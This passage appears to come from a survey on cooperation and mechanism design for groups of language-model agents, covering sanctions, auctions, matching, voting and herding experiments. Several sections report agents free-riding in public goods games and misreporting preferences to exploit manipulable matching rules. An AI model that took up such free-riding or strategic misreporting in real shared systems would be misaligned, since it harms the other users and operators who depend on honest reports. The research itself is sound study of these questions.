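| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The reasoning models (o1 and o3-mini) contributed less than the others, and most of them often avoided the sanctioning group. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini justified contributing nothing by pointing out that nobody there could enforce cooperation. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini joined the sanctioning group every time but still contributed only about half its tokens.

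All the models handed out more rewards than punishments, whereas people mostly punished. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, while each punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from its target. This may be why o3-mini at high effort earned just 37 tokens per agent per round, less than the 40 agents would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned. The 37-token figure comes from a single run, as do all the o1-preview results in the table.

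Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these experiments in early 2025, and the contrast between reasoning and other models has since faded. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and the Qwen model also defected almost always when there was no device. The instructions probably matter too. GPT-4o always contributed more than 5 tokens in the sanctioning experiment, where the prompt set no goal. But it kept its unit about 80% of the time in *CoopEval*'s one-round public goods game, where the prompt told it to maximise its points. The games also differ in other ways, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

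### What agents see of one another

Repetition, reputation and peer sanctions all require agents to see what others did. Ilami and Heydari (2026) report in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* that seeing more can also make cooperation worse. They had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six games for 20 rounds each. By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round. The researchers then added up to 90 links, the maximum possible, each showing one agent the past actions of another.

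The effect of adding links depended on the game's incentives. In two coordination games and a game about discovering good options, more links tended to raise welfare or leave it unchanged. In the El Farol game and two public goods games, more links tended to lower it, and groups in the ordinary public goods game did best with no links at all. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to imitation. In every game but El Farol, agents moved towards the actions they saw others take, so free-riding spread once it had become common.

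How 40 links were arranged made almost no difference in the first three games. In the three games where visibility did harm, the worst arrangement was two tightly linked clusters with few connections between them, apparently because bad habits could take hold inside a cluster.

This result comes from one small model, and larger ones may respond differently. Hu and colleagues found that showing each member's contributions made groups of GPT-4.1, Gemini and DeepSeek agents more cooperative. Imitation and punishment are also hard to tell apart in a public goods game, because an agent that copies a free-rider and one that retaliates against it both stop contributing. A designer who wants to publish records should first check whether seeing the records makes agents contribute more or less.

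### Who has to enforce each device

| Device | Who enforces it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | An operator that sees each agent's actions and can charge its owner | Monitoring and wrongful fines |
| Peer sanctions | The agents | Tokens spent and destroyed, and members who leave the punishing to others |
| Repetition | The agents, by withholding cooperation | Cooperation lost after a deviation or an accident |
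| Reputation | The agents, with the help of a reliable record-keeper | Record-keeping and loss of privacy |
| Mediator | A third party that acts on the agents' behalf | Loss of control over one's own agent |
| Contract | A third party that sees actions and can move money between agents | Monitoring, and deposits to cover the payments |

Some of these mechanisms need an outside party, and the operator of a shared API is well placed to act as one. It already counts requests and bills accounts, so it could charge for heavy use at little extra cost, or act as a mediator by throttling the assistants that agree to it. When assistants from different companies deal with one another directly, there may be no party that they all trust and that sees all their actions. Without one, they can rely only on repeated interaction and on reputation based on whatever records they can share, the mechanisms that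 worked least well in *CoopEval*.

Those devices also fail if agents can change their names. Under the standing rule, newcomers count as good, so an agent that takes a new name every round can defect against a cooperating partner each time and earn 3, while an honest agent earns 2. Charging more than 1 for each new name would remove the advantage, but someone has to issue the names and collect the fee.

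## What mechanism design guarantees

Fines, contracts and reputation all respond to what agents have done. A designer may also need to know something that only the agents know. Suppose an operator has one free computing slot, and three assistants want it for their users, who value it at 10, 7 and 4 units. The total payoff is highest if the first assistant gets the slot, but the operator can't see these values. If the operator simply asks for them, every assistant does best by naming a huge number. If the winner has to pay its own bid, an honest bid of 10 earns the first assistant nothing, so it will bid less. It may then bid too little and lose the slot to the second assistant.

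Mechanism design is the study of rules under which agents do best by being honest. Its main results are theorems, so they hold for any agent that meets their assumptions. Only experiments can show whether a particular language model meets those assumptions.

### Honest bidding for one slot

The economist William Vickrey published a solution in 1961. The highest bidder wins, but pays the second-highest bid.

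Suppose an agent values the slot at *v* and the highest bid among the others is *m*. If the agent bids more than *m*, it wins and pays *m*, so it gains *v* − *m* however high its bid was. If it bids less than *m*, it gains 0. An honest bid of *v* always gets the better of these two results, because it wins when *v* is above *m* and loses when *v* is below *m*. If *v* equals *m*, both results are worth 0. The agent doesn't have to know or guess *m*, so honesty is a dominant strategy and the auction is strategy-proof.

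If the other two agents bid honestly, these are the possible results for each agent:

| Value | Highest other bid | Gain from an honest bid | What a lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | A bid below 7 loses the slot and the gain of 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | A bid above 10 wins the slot at a loss of 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | A bid above 10 wins the slot at a loss of 6 |

The proof assumes that an agent knows its value and cares only about that value minus its payment. An assistant may not know what a slot is worth if its user never said. The proof also assumes that the operator follows its own rule. An operator that can read the bids could see a highest bid of 10, invent a rival bid of 9.99, and charge the winner 9.99.

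### Why honest mechanisms are enough

There are many other ways to allocate a slot, such as several rounds of haggling or an auction with entry fees. Theorists don't have to examine each one because of the revelation principle. If a mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, a simpler mechanism can achieve the same outcome by asking agents for their private information, with honest answers as an equilibrium. Economists developed the principle between 1973 and 1979, according to Novikov's survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026).

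The proof constructs a mechanism that carries out each agent's equilibrium strategy for it. Suppose three agents bid for a slot, the winner pays its own bid, and each agent's value for the slot is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum. In equilibrium, each agent bids two thirds of its value. The operator could instead ask for the values and enter two thirds of each as a bid, with the same result. If an agent gained by overstating its value under the new rule, it would also have gained by bidding more under the old one, so the old bids wouldn't have been an equilibrium.

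To prove that no mechanism can reach some goal, it is therefore enough to show that no honest one can. But the principle gives a designer less than it may seem to. Honesty in this example is only an equilibrium, so it is the best choice if the other agents are honest too and their values follow the expected pattern. The stronger requirement, that honesty be dominant, appears in Novikov's survey as the condition

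*uᵢ*(*F*(*θᵢ*, *θ*₋ᵢ), *θᵢ*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*F*(*θᵢ′*, *θ*₋ᵢ), *θᵢ*)

where *θᵢ* is what agent *i* privately knows, *θᵢ′* is any false report, *θ*₋ᵢ is what the others report, *F* turns reports into an outcome and *uᵢ* is the agent's payoff. The condition must hold for every agent, every lie and every combination of other reports.

A mechanism with an honest equilibrium may also have dishonest ones. Researchers use the price of anarchy to measure how bad the worst of these equilibria can be.

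### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea to group decisions of any kind in the early 1970s. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each agent reports how much it values every possible outcome. The mechanism chooses the outcome *x* with the highest total reported value, then charges each agent for the loss that its presence causes the others:

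*pᵢ* = max over *y* of Σⱼ≠ᵢ *rⱼ*(*y*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *rⱼ*(*x*)

Here *rⱼ*(*x*) is the value that agent *j* reports for outcome *x*. The first term is the best total the others could get without agent *i*, and the second is the total they get with agent *i* present. In the auction, the others would get 7 without the first agent and get nothing with it, so it pays 7. If the operator has two slots, the first two agents win and each pays 4, because each keeps the third agent from getting a slot.

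Honesty is a dominant strategy here too. An agent's payoff is its true value for *x*, plus the others' reported values for *x*, minus the first term of the formula. The agent can't affect the subtracted term, which depends only on the others' reports. If it reports honestly, the mechanism chooses *x* to maximise the sum of the other two, so lying can't increase its payoff.

The same rule works for projects that affect everyone. Suppose an upgrade to a shared server would leave one agent worse off by 10 and two others better off by 4 each. Honest reports of −10, +4 and +4 add up to −2, so the mechanism rejects the upgrade. The opponent pays 8, the total the other two would have gained if it had not taken part. The supporters pay nothing, because removing either one would not change the decision.

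This is the right decision, but the opponent ends up 8 units worse off than if nobody had proposed the upgrade, so it would rather not have such a mechanism at all. The 8 units also have to leave the group, because giving them to the supporters would give the supporters a reason to provoke the payment.

### Honesty, efficiency and a balanced budget

A better payment rule can't remove these drawbacks entirely. In *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, Green and Laffont (1977) proved that the mechanisms Groves had proposed are exactly those that have dominant strategies and produce Pareto-optimal results, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A Groves mechanism charges each agent its VCG payment, plus or minus an amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. Green and Laffont's proof allowed agents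 to have any preferences, and Holmstrom (1979) showed that the result also holds for many narrower ranges, such as all values between 0 and 10.

This uniqueness lets us prove that the budget can't always balance. Suppose two agents own a slot jointly and want to give it to whichever values it more. Let *W* be the higher of their two values. Under any Groves mechanism, the first agent's payoff is *W* − *h*₁, where *h*₁ depends only on the second agent's value, and the second agent's is *W* − *h*₂, where *h*₂ depends only on the first agent's. If no money enters or leaves the pair, their payoffs must add up to *W*, so *W* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. Add *W* for the values (10, 10) to *W* for (4, 4), then do the same for (10, 4) and (4, 10). If the budget always balanced, the two sums would be equal, because both contain the same four *h* terms, but the first is 10 + 4 = 14 and the second is 10 + 10 = 20.

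An operator that sells the slot keeps the payment as revenue, but agents that own the slot together can get part of it back. With values of 10, 7 and 4, each agent could receive a third of the lower of the other two bids, which returns 5 of the 7 units paid. Honest bidding remains a dominant strategy because no agent's rebate depends on its own bid.

A designer can avoid the waste by settling for Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, cite a 1977 result by Groves and John Ledyard that in some games for providing public goods, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. But each agent's best choice then depends on what the others do, so the agent has to predict or learn their behaviour.

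### Trades that should happen but don't

Requiring voluntary participation makes the problem harder still. Suppose one assistant holds a slot worth 3 to its user, and another assistant's user values the slot at 8. A trade would create a gain of 5, but neither assistant knows how much the slot is worth to the other's user.

When the seller values the slot at 3 and the buyer values it at 8, the buyer can pay at most 3 if honest reporting is to be a dominant strategy and trade is to happen whenever it creates a gain. A buyer that valued the slot at 3.01 would also have to trade, and couldn't be charged more than 3.01. If a buyer with a value of 8 had to pay more than that, it would report 3.01 instead. By the same reasoning, the seller must receive at least 8. Someone outside the trade then has to contribute at least 5, which is the entire gain from the trade.

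*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that this problem remains even if the honesty requirement is relaxed so that honesty only has to be each agent's best choice on average when the other is honest too. If the buyer's and seller's values are independent and either could be higher, no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade unless it forces agents to take part or receives a subsidy.

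The loss can be modest. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the best mechanism without a subsidy makes the trade only if the buyer's value is at least 2.5 above the seller's, and captures 84% of the possible gains. A fixed price of 5, which each side can accept or refuse, captures 75%, needs no subsidy, and makes honesty each side's best strategy whatever the other does. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) proves that when the seller's median value is below the buyer's, some fixed price always captures at least half the possible gains.

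The theorem also depends on how many agents trade and what they care about. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) lists several results showing that the loss disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, which favours a large exchange over private deals between two assistants. It also shows that two agents can sometimes trade efficiently if their payoffs aren't simply value minus payment. All these results rely on money. Without it, honesty is much harder to secure, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting rules shows.

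### Lies that work together

A dominant strategy protects a mechanism against a single liar, but not against several who lie together. In the server example, suppose both supporters report +11 instead of +4. The reports now add up to 12, so the mechanism approves the upgrade. Neither supporter pays, because the other two reports add up to 1, which is enough for approval without that supporter's report. Each supporter gains 4 and the opponent loses 10, so total welfare falls from 0 to −2.

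One supporter can't do this alone. If it reports +11 while the other honestly reports +4, the upgrade goes ahead, but the liar pays 6, more than the 4 it gains. Once both report +11, however, neither can gain by reporting honestly instead. The two lies are part of a Nash equilibrium, so the supporters don't need a binding agreement. Learning agents might reach such an equilibrium without discussing it.

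### One operator, several agents

Two supporters have to coordinate their lies, but a single operator can submit both false reports itself. A company that would gain 8 from the upgrade loses if it enters one honest agent, because the opponent's 10 is larger. If it instead enters two assistants that each report +11, it gets the upgrade without paying anything.

Makoto Yokoo and colleagues studied this kind of manipulation in auctions and named it false-name bidding. Suppose an operator uses VCG to sell two slots. One agent needs both for a job worth 10 and has no use for a single slot. A second agent values each slot at 4, or 8 for the pair. If both agents report their values honestly, the first gets both slots and pays 8.

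The second agent now enters under two names and reports a value of 10 for one slot under each. Its reports add up to 20, so it beats the first agent. Removing either name would leave the others' total reported value at 10, so the agent pays nothing under either name. Total welfare falls from 10 to 8 and the operator's revenue from 8 to 0.

In a one-slot auction, an operator gains nothing by bidding under a second name, because the extra bid can only raise the price. But Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in 2004 that when agents may want combinations of items, no auction can both be efficient in every case and prevent bidders from gaining by using false names. This is consistent with the VCG theorem, which takes the set of agents as given. On an open platform, operators choose how many agents to enter, so they can manipulate the population composition.

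As with reputation, the platform could charge for each name, but here the fee would have to exceed 4, which would keep out honest agents that expect to gain less than that. Verifying who operates each agent would avoid excluding them, but the platform would need a trusted party to check identities.

### Making honesty obvious

To behave as the theorems predict, an agent still has to work out, or take on trust, that honesty is best. People often fail to do so, even in second-price auctions. They do better in an ascending clock auction, where the price rises from zero and each bidder decides whether to stay in or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the last rival left. If all bidders stay in until the price reaches their own value for the item, the result is the same as with honest sealed bids in a second-price auction.

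Shengwu Li explained the difference in 2017 with a condition stricter than strategy-proofness, called obvious strategy-proofness. A mechanism meets it if, at every point where an agent could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

If an agent values a slot at 7, an honest bid in the sealed auction may earn it nothing, while a bid of 11 could earn it almost 7 if the other bids are close to zero. To see that honesty is still better, the agent has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. In the clock auction, the agent never has to think about what the others might do. At a price of 5, leaving earns 0, while staying with the intention of leaving at 7 earns at least 0. At a price above 7, leaving earns 0, while staying earns at most 0.

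### Language models as bidders

By the revelation principle, the sealed auction can achieve anything the clock can. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether language models bid equally well in both. Three bidders each received a random value between $0 and $49. In the clock auction, they didn't learn when others had left, so it gave them no extra information. The table shows how far bids were from the true value on average:

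| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too little on average in the sealed auction, whereas people tend to bid too much. The averages understate the errors because high and low bids cancel out. Claude's sealed bids were typically about $2 away from its value.

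The most common plan in the sealed auctions was to bid just below one's value and keep the difference as profit. This makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but not when it pays the second-highest bid. GPT-4o bid 82 to 88% of its value on average whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. It seems to have applied a familiar rule of thumb without adapting it to the payment rule.

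An operator that can't switch to a clock auction can explain the sealed auction better. When Zhu and colleagues told the models that a bid decides "IF you win, not WHAT you pay", the average error in their bids, whether too high or too low, fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29. Neither improvement was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for all 20 prompts they had tried. Asking the models to think about what the other bidders would do raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Thinking about other bidders can't help an agent that has a dominant strategy, and it may give a model reasons to abandon that strategy.

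The models' written plans were a poor guide to whether a prompt had worked. None of the 600 plans written after the "IF you win" explanation repeated its point, although the bids improved. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, but had no clear effect on the bids. A designer should therefore judge a prompt by what agents bid rather than by how well they explain their bids.

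Zhu and colleagues chose these older models because they still make mistakes. With the standard instructions, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by only 3 cents on average. But when the prompt described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of these plans, it had mistaken the auction for one in which the winner pays its own bid, and had correctly derived the best bid for that auction. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

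### Matching without payments

Operators sometimes have to assign places without charging for them. They can use deferred acceptance, in which agents apply to places in their order of preference. Each place provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no one is rejected. An agent loses nothing by trying its favourite first, because it can still displace a lower-priority applicant at its second choice. Honest ranking is therefore a dominant strategy for the applicants. If everyone ranks honestly, the result is also stable, meaning that no agent would prefer a place that is empty or held by an agent with lower priority there.

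*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared several such mechanisms with free negotiation. Five agents sought places with five others. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 without reasoning or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers varied the preferences and described the market as a job market, high-school admissions or nursery places, running 100 trials per combination. All agents knew one another's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find.

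Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners for up to 30 rounds, the best setting reached only 60%. When they could choose whom to approach, most settings stayed below 70%, but a few came close to 100%.

The models also reported their preferences honestly more often than people had in earlier experiments. For the first two mechanisms in the table, Hoshino and colleagues used the instructions and preferences from an experiment on people, but the comparison for the third is looser.

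| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for applicants | Honest people | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | about 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

In random serial dictatorship, agents take turns in random order, each receiving their favourite remaining place. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance removes applications that were eventually rejected and whose only effect was to displace someone else. This can get applicants better places, but it also lets some of them gain by lying about their preferences. People were more honest under this version than under the original deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof. The reverse was true of the models, as theory predicts.

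Theory predicted behavior less well under top trading cycles, in which agents exchange their priorities for places. This mechanism is also strategy-proof, but Gemini reported its preferences honestly only about 70 to 90% of the time, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. GPT-5.2 misreported its preferences more often when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools, although the game was the same. The theorem doesn't explain either difference, because honesty is a dominant strategy regardless of what the places are or how complicated the procedure is.

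Under the Boston mechanism, places fill up permanently round by round, so honest agents can miss out on their second choice because others ranked it first. The language-model agents often misreported their preferences under this mechanism, and those that did frequently got better places. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, misreporting more often backfired. If an operator uses a manipulable rule because people rarely exploit it, language models may still exploit it.

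Wording also affects how often models make errors in matching. Zhu and colleagues had their four older models rank four schools under deferred acceptance, and on average the models put 4.2% of pairs in the wrong order. The reassurance "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" cut this to 0.2%. Asking the models to consider what they would do after a first rejection raised it to 7.8%, and asking what others expected of them raised it to 9.1%. In an obviously strategy-proof version, the models answered yes-or-no questions about one school at a time. Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors and Claude got 8.2% of its decisions wrong, though these figures can't be compared directly with errors in complete rankings. Such a version exists only for certain priority orders, so a designer can't always choose it.

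Hoshino and colleagues' prompts never named a mechanism or mentioned dominant strategies, but the agents sometimes did both in their reasoning, apparently because they recognised the mechanisms from their training data. A designer can't count on models recognising a new rule, even if it is provably strategy-proof. Unfamiliar wording can also be enough to make a model mistake one rule for another, as Sonnet 5's errors show.

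## What voting rules guarantee

Charging agents for the effect of their reports can keep them honest, but many groups of agents make decisions without payments. Language models that solve a problem together mostly choose an answer by majority vote, by consensus or by letting a judge decide, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025).

The guarantees a voting rule offers depend on why the agents disagree. They may want different things, as when assistants vote on a rate limit that suits some of their users better than others. Or they may all want the correct answer to a question but disagree about what it is.

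### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three agents rank three options. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority votes between pairs of options therefore form a cycle, and every option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of turning individual rankings into a group ranking would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their modern form:

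- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every agent prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y*.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no agent whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks *x* against *y* depends only on how each agent ranks *x* against *y*.

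Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of agents (at least two), no method meets all five conditions.

Majority votes between pairs violate social ordering because they don't always produce a ranking. The Borda count always produces one but violates independence. With three options, it gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. If three agents rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If two of the first three agents switch to ACB, B drops to 5 points and A wins, although no agent has changed the order in which it ranks A and B.

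Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. The theorem therefore doesn't cover methods in which agents submit grades or scores, or mechanisms that measure preferences in money. It also doesn't show that a method fails often. A cycle arises only with a particular pattern of disagreement, and a group whose members mostly agree may never produce one.

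### Why agents may vote dishonestly

The Borda example also shows how agents can manipulate a vote. The two agents that switched to ACB prefer A to B, so they would gain from submitting ACB even if their true ranking were ABC.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that under nearly every voting rule an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking, and Mark Satterthwaite published the same result in 1975. The theorem covers rules that accept any ranking, involve no chance and always name a single winner (the handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* calls single-winner rules "resolute"). If at least three options can win under such a rule, either one agent is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or for some combination of rankings an agent can get a result it prefers by misreporting its own.

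*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three agents vote by plurality. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | ABC | BCA | CBA | A, on the tie-break |
| Agent 3 lies | ABC | BCA | BCA | B, with two votes |

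Agent 3 likes A least, but A wins if it votes honestly. It can get its second choice, B, by ranking B first. This is the best it can do, because no ballot it casts can make its first choice, C, win.

Replacing the ballots with a negotiation doesn't avoid this result, because Gibbard derived it from a more general theorem about game forms, which are games without payoffs attached. The theorem covers any procedure in which agents' actions determine the outcome. If three or more outcomes are possible and no agent is a dictator, some agent will sometimes lack a dominant strategy.

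With only two options, a majority vote is strategy-proof, because an agent that votes for the option it likes less can only help that option win. Picking one agent at random and adopting its favourite option is also strategy-proof, but the group must then accept an eccentric member's choice whenever that member is drawn.

### Do language models vote strategically?

The theorem guarantees that an opportunity to lie exists, but an agent still has to find it. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues tested whether language models can find such opportunities, using a benchmark of 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under five voting rules. In half of the elections, the voter the model plays could gain by misreporting. The model sees its own true ranking and everyone else's ballots, and a program checks its answer against every ballot it could have cast. The prompt asks for an honest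 vote, asks for the best possible winner, mentions that honesty matters, or tells the model to act as an expert in voting theory.

The paper contains no results from language models, so the question is still open. It does report that random ballots improve the result in 22% of the elections where lying can help, and are dishonest in 93% of those where it can't. Their success rate is 13% under the Borda count and 30% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. A model with a 25% success rate would therefore do better than chance under the Borda count but not under instant-runoff voting.

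The voting rules that are easiest to manipulate through skill may not be the ones that are easiest to manipulate by luck. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of more than 100,000 small neural networks trained to vote with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for these networks to manipulate, and instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard.

It would be risky to assume that language models will vote honestly. In matching experiments by Hoshino and colleagues, agents often misreported their preferences under a rule that rewards doing so. Five options allow only 120 rankings, so an assistant that can run code could try all of them in a moment if it knew or could guess the other ballots. With many options, manipulation can be too hard to compute, as some theorists have hoped.

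### Choosing the median

The impossibility theorems assume that agents may hold any ranking, but a designer can sometimes rule some rankings out. Suppose five assistants vote on a rate limit, with ideal limits of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 100 requests per minute. Preferences are single-peaked if each agent has one ideal point and, on either side of it, likes options less the further away they are.

If the operator adopts the average of the reports, 44, agents have reason to exaggerate. The agent that wants 60 can report 140, which moves the average to 60. If the operator adopts the median, 30, the same agent can't gain by misreporting, because any report above 30 leaves the median unchanged and a report below 30 can only lower it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the agents below the median, and the agent at the median already has what it wants, so honesty is a dominant strategy for every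 agent.

The median also resists coordinated lying. To raise it, at least one agent that reported 30 or less would have to report more than 30, and the new median would be further from that agent's ideal. Majority votes can't cycle either. The median beats any higher limit with the votes of the three agents at 10, 20 and 30, and any lower limit with the votes of those at 30, 60 and 100.

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies which other rules have this property. It considers rules that ask each agent only for its peak, treat all agents alike and never pick an option when another would suit everyone better. Every strategy-proof rule of this kind adds fixed ballots, one fewer than there are agents, and takes the median of all the ballots. With five agents, the designer adds four fixed ballots. Placing two at the bottom of the scale and two at the top gives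 the ordinary median of the agents' peaks. Placing all four at the bottom selects the lowest peak, so any one assistant can hold the limit down. The designer can therefore choose how cautious the rule is without giving any agent a reason to lie.

All this depends on the options lying on a single line that every agent recognises. An assistant that could work with a very low limit or a very high one, but not with anything in between, would violate this condition. A vote on the limit and the price together might also violate it.

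The median also doesn't protect against extra voters. If the owner of the assistant that wants 100 enters two more copies of it, the median rises from 30 to 60. With four more copies, it reaches 100.

### When there is a correct answer

Tillmann infers from Arrow's theorem that no decision process for a group of problem-solving agents can be optimal. That follows only if the process must meet Arrow's conditions, which make less sense when the agents are trying to establish a fact. In that case, rules can be ranked by how often they produce the right answer, and even dictatorship may be best. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time, four others are right 60% of the time, and they err independently. A majority vote of all five is right 79% of the time, so the group would do better to let the first agent decide.

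With agents of equal ability, voting looks much better. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers and an odd number *n* of agents, each right with probability *p* independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of *n*. For five agents that are each right 70% of the time, the calculation has three parts:

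- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. This rises to 92% with 11 such agents and 98% with 25, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. If each agent is right less than half the time, adding agents makes the majority less accurate. At *p* = 0.4, the majority is right 32% of the time with five agents and only 15% with 25.

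Independence does most of the work here. If the five agents are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right exactly when the model is, 70% of the time. Mixed electorates lie in between:

| Electorate (each agent right 70% of the time) | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five independent agents | 84% |
| Two identical copies and three independent agents | 78% |
| Three identical copies and two independent agents | 70% |
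| Five identical copies | 70% |

When three of the five agents are copies of one another, they win every vote and the other two have no effect on the result. Counting the copies as one voter would bring the group's accuracy back up to 78%, the same as that of three independent agents. Deciding who votes can therefore matter as much as the voting rule.

Copies of an agent rarely make exactly the same errors. Suppose that on a share *r* of questions all agents give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the rest they err independently. However many agents vote, the majority is right at most 1 − 0.3*r* of the time. At *r* = 0.5 the limit is 85%, barely above what five fully independent agents achieve. A designer in this position gains more from finding one agent that errs differently than from adding a hundred more copies.

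Anyone who can add copies of an agent also gains votes, without the false bids they would need in an auction. Giving one vote to each owner instead of each agent would prevent this, if the operator can verify who owns which agents. It wouldn't make the agents' errors independent, since different owners may well be running the same model.

### When agents see earlier votes

Independent agents can lose their independence by watching one another. Suppose agents vote in turn, each with private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each sees all earlier votes. The first follows its evidence, and so does the second, assuming it trusts its own evidence when that conflicts with the first vote. If both vote the same way, a third agent with contrary evidence has two signals against one and sensibly votes with them. Every later agent is in the same position, so its own evidence no longer affects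 its vote. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair.

Both agents in a pair are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. The group therefore ends up on the right answer with probability 0.49/0.58, or 84%. A thousand agents voting in turn do about as well as five voting in secret, even though all thousand reason correctly.

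In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for such cascades in 13 models. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents saw no recommendations. Eight groups of 720 saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and eight more groups also saw the list sorted by that number.

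Seeing the counts shifted all 13 models' recommendations away from their independent choices. The average shift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when lists were unsorted, and about four times as large when they were sorted. The groups also diverged from one another. For every model, when lists were sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. Naming conventions form through similar feedback, but here the agents were supposed to judge quality and gained nothing by matching each other's choices.

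In 15 of the 16 human groups, people eventually corrected themselves, and their choices followed the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Among the language models, the change went in both directions, and it averaged close to zero with sorted lists.

The comparison with people is loose, because people listened to music while the models read lyrics. The models also differed a lot. GPT-5 departed from its independent choices about as far as people did with sorted lists, and Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as far. Models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to herd less, so newer models may too. None of the groups mixed models. The experiment also doesn't measure how many errors herding causes, because no song was the correct answer.

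These results suggest two simple precautions. An operator can hide the tally until everyone has voted. If agents must see it, the operator can have each one examine more options for itself, since letting each agent pick 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding. But hiding the tally won't remove a bias that all copies of a model share. Independent groups of the same model gave nearly identical results, which shows that the model's preferences are stable but doesn't show whether its judgement is sound.

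### An error guarantee for a debating group

Debate is designed to expose agents to one another's views. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss exam questions with ten possible answers over four rounds. The three disagreed at first on 1,963 of 4,158 questions, and 24% of these ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer, compared with about 5% of the questions on which they agreed from the start. Disputed questions are probably harder, so debate may not have caused all of the difference. Still, an operator shouldn't treat agreement reached after discussion as if the agents had reached it independently.

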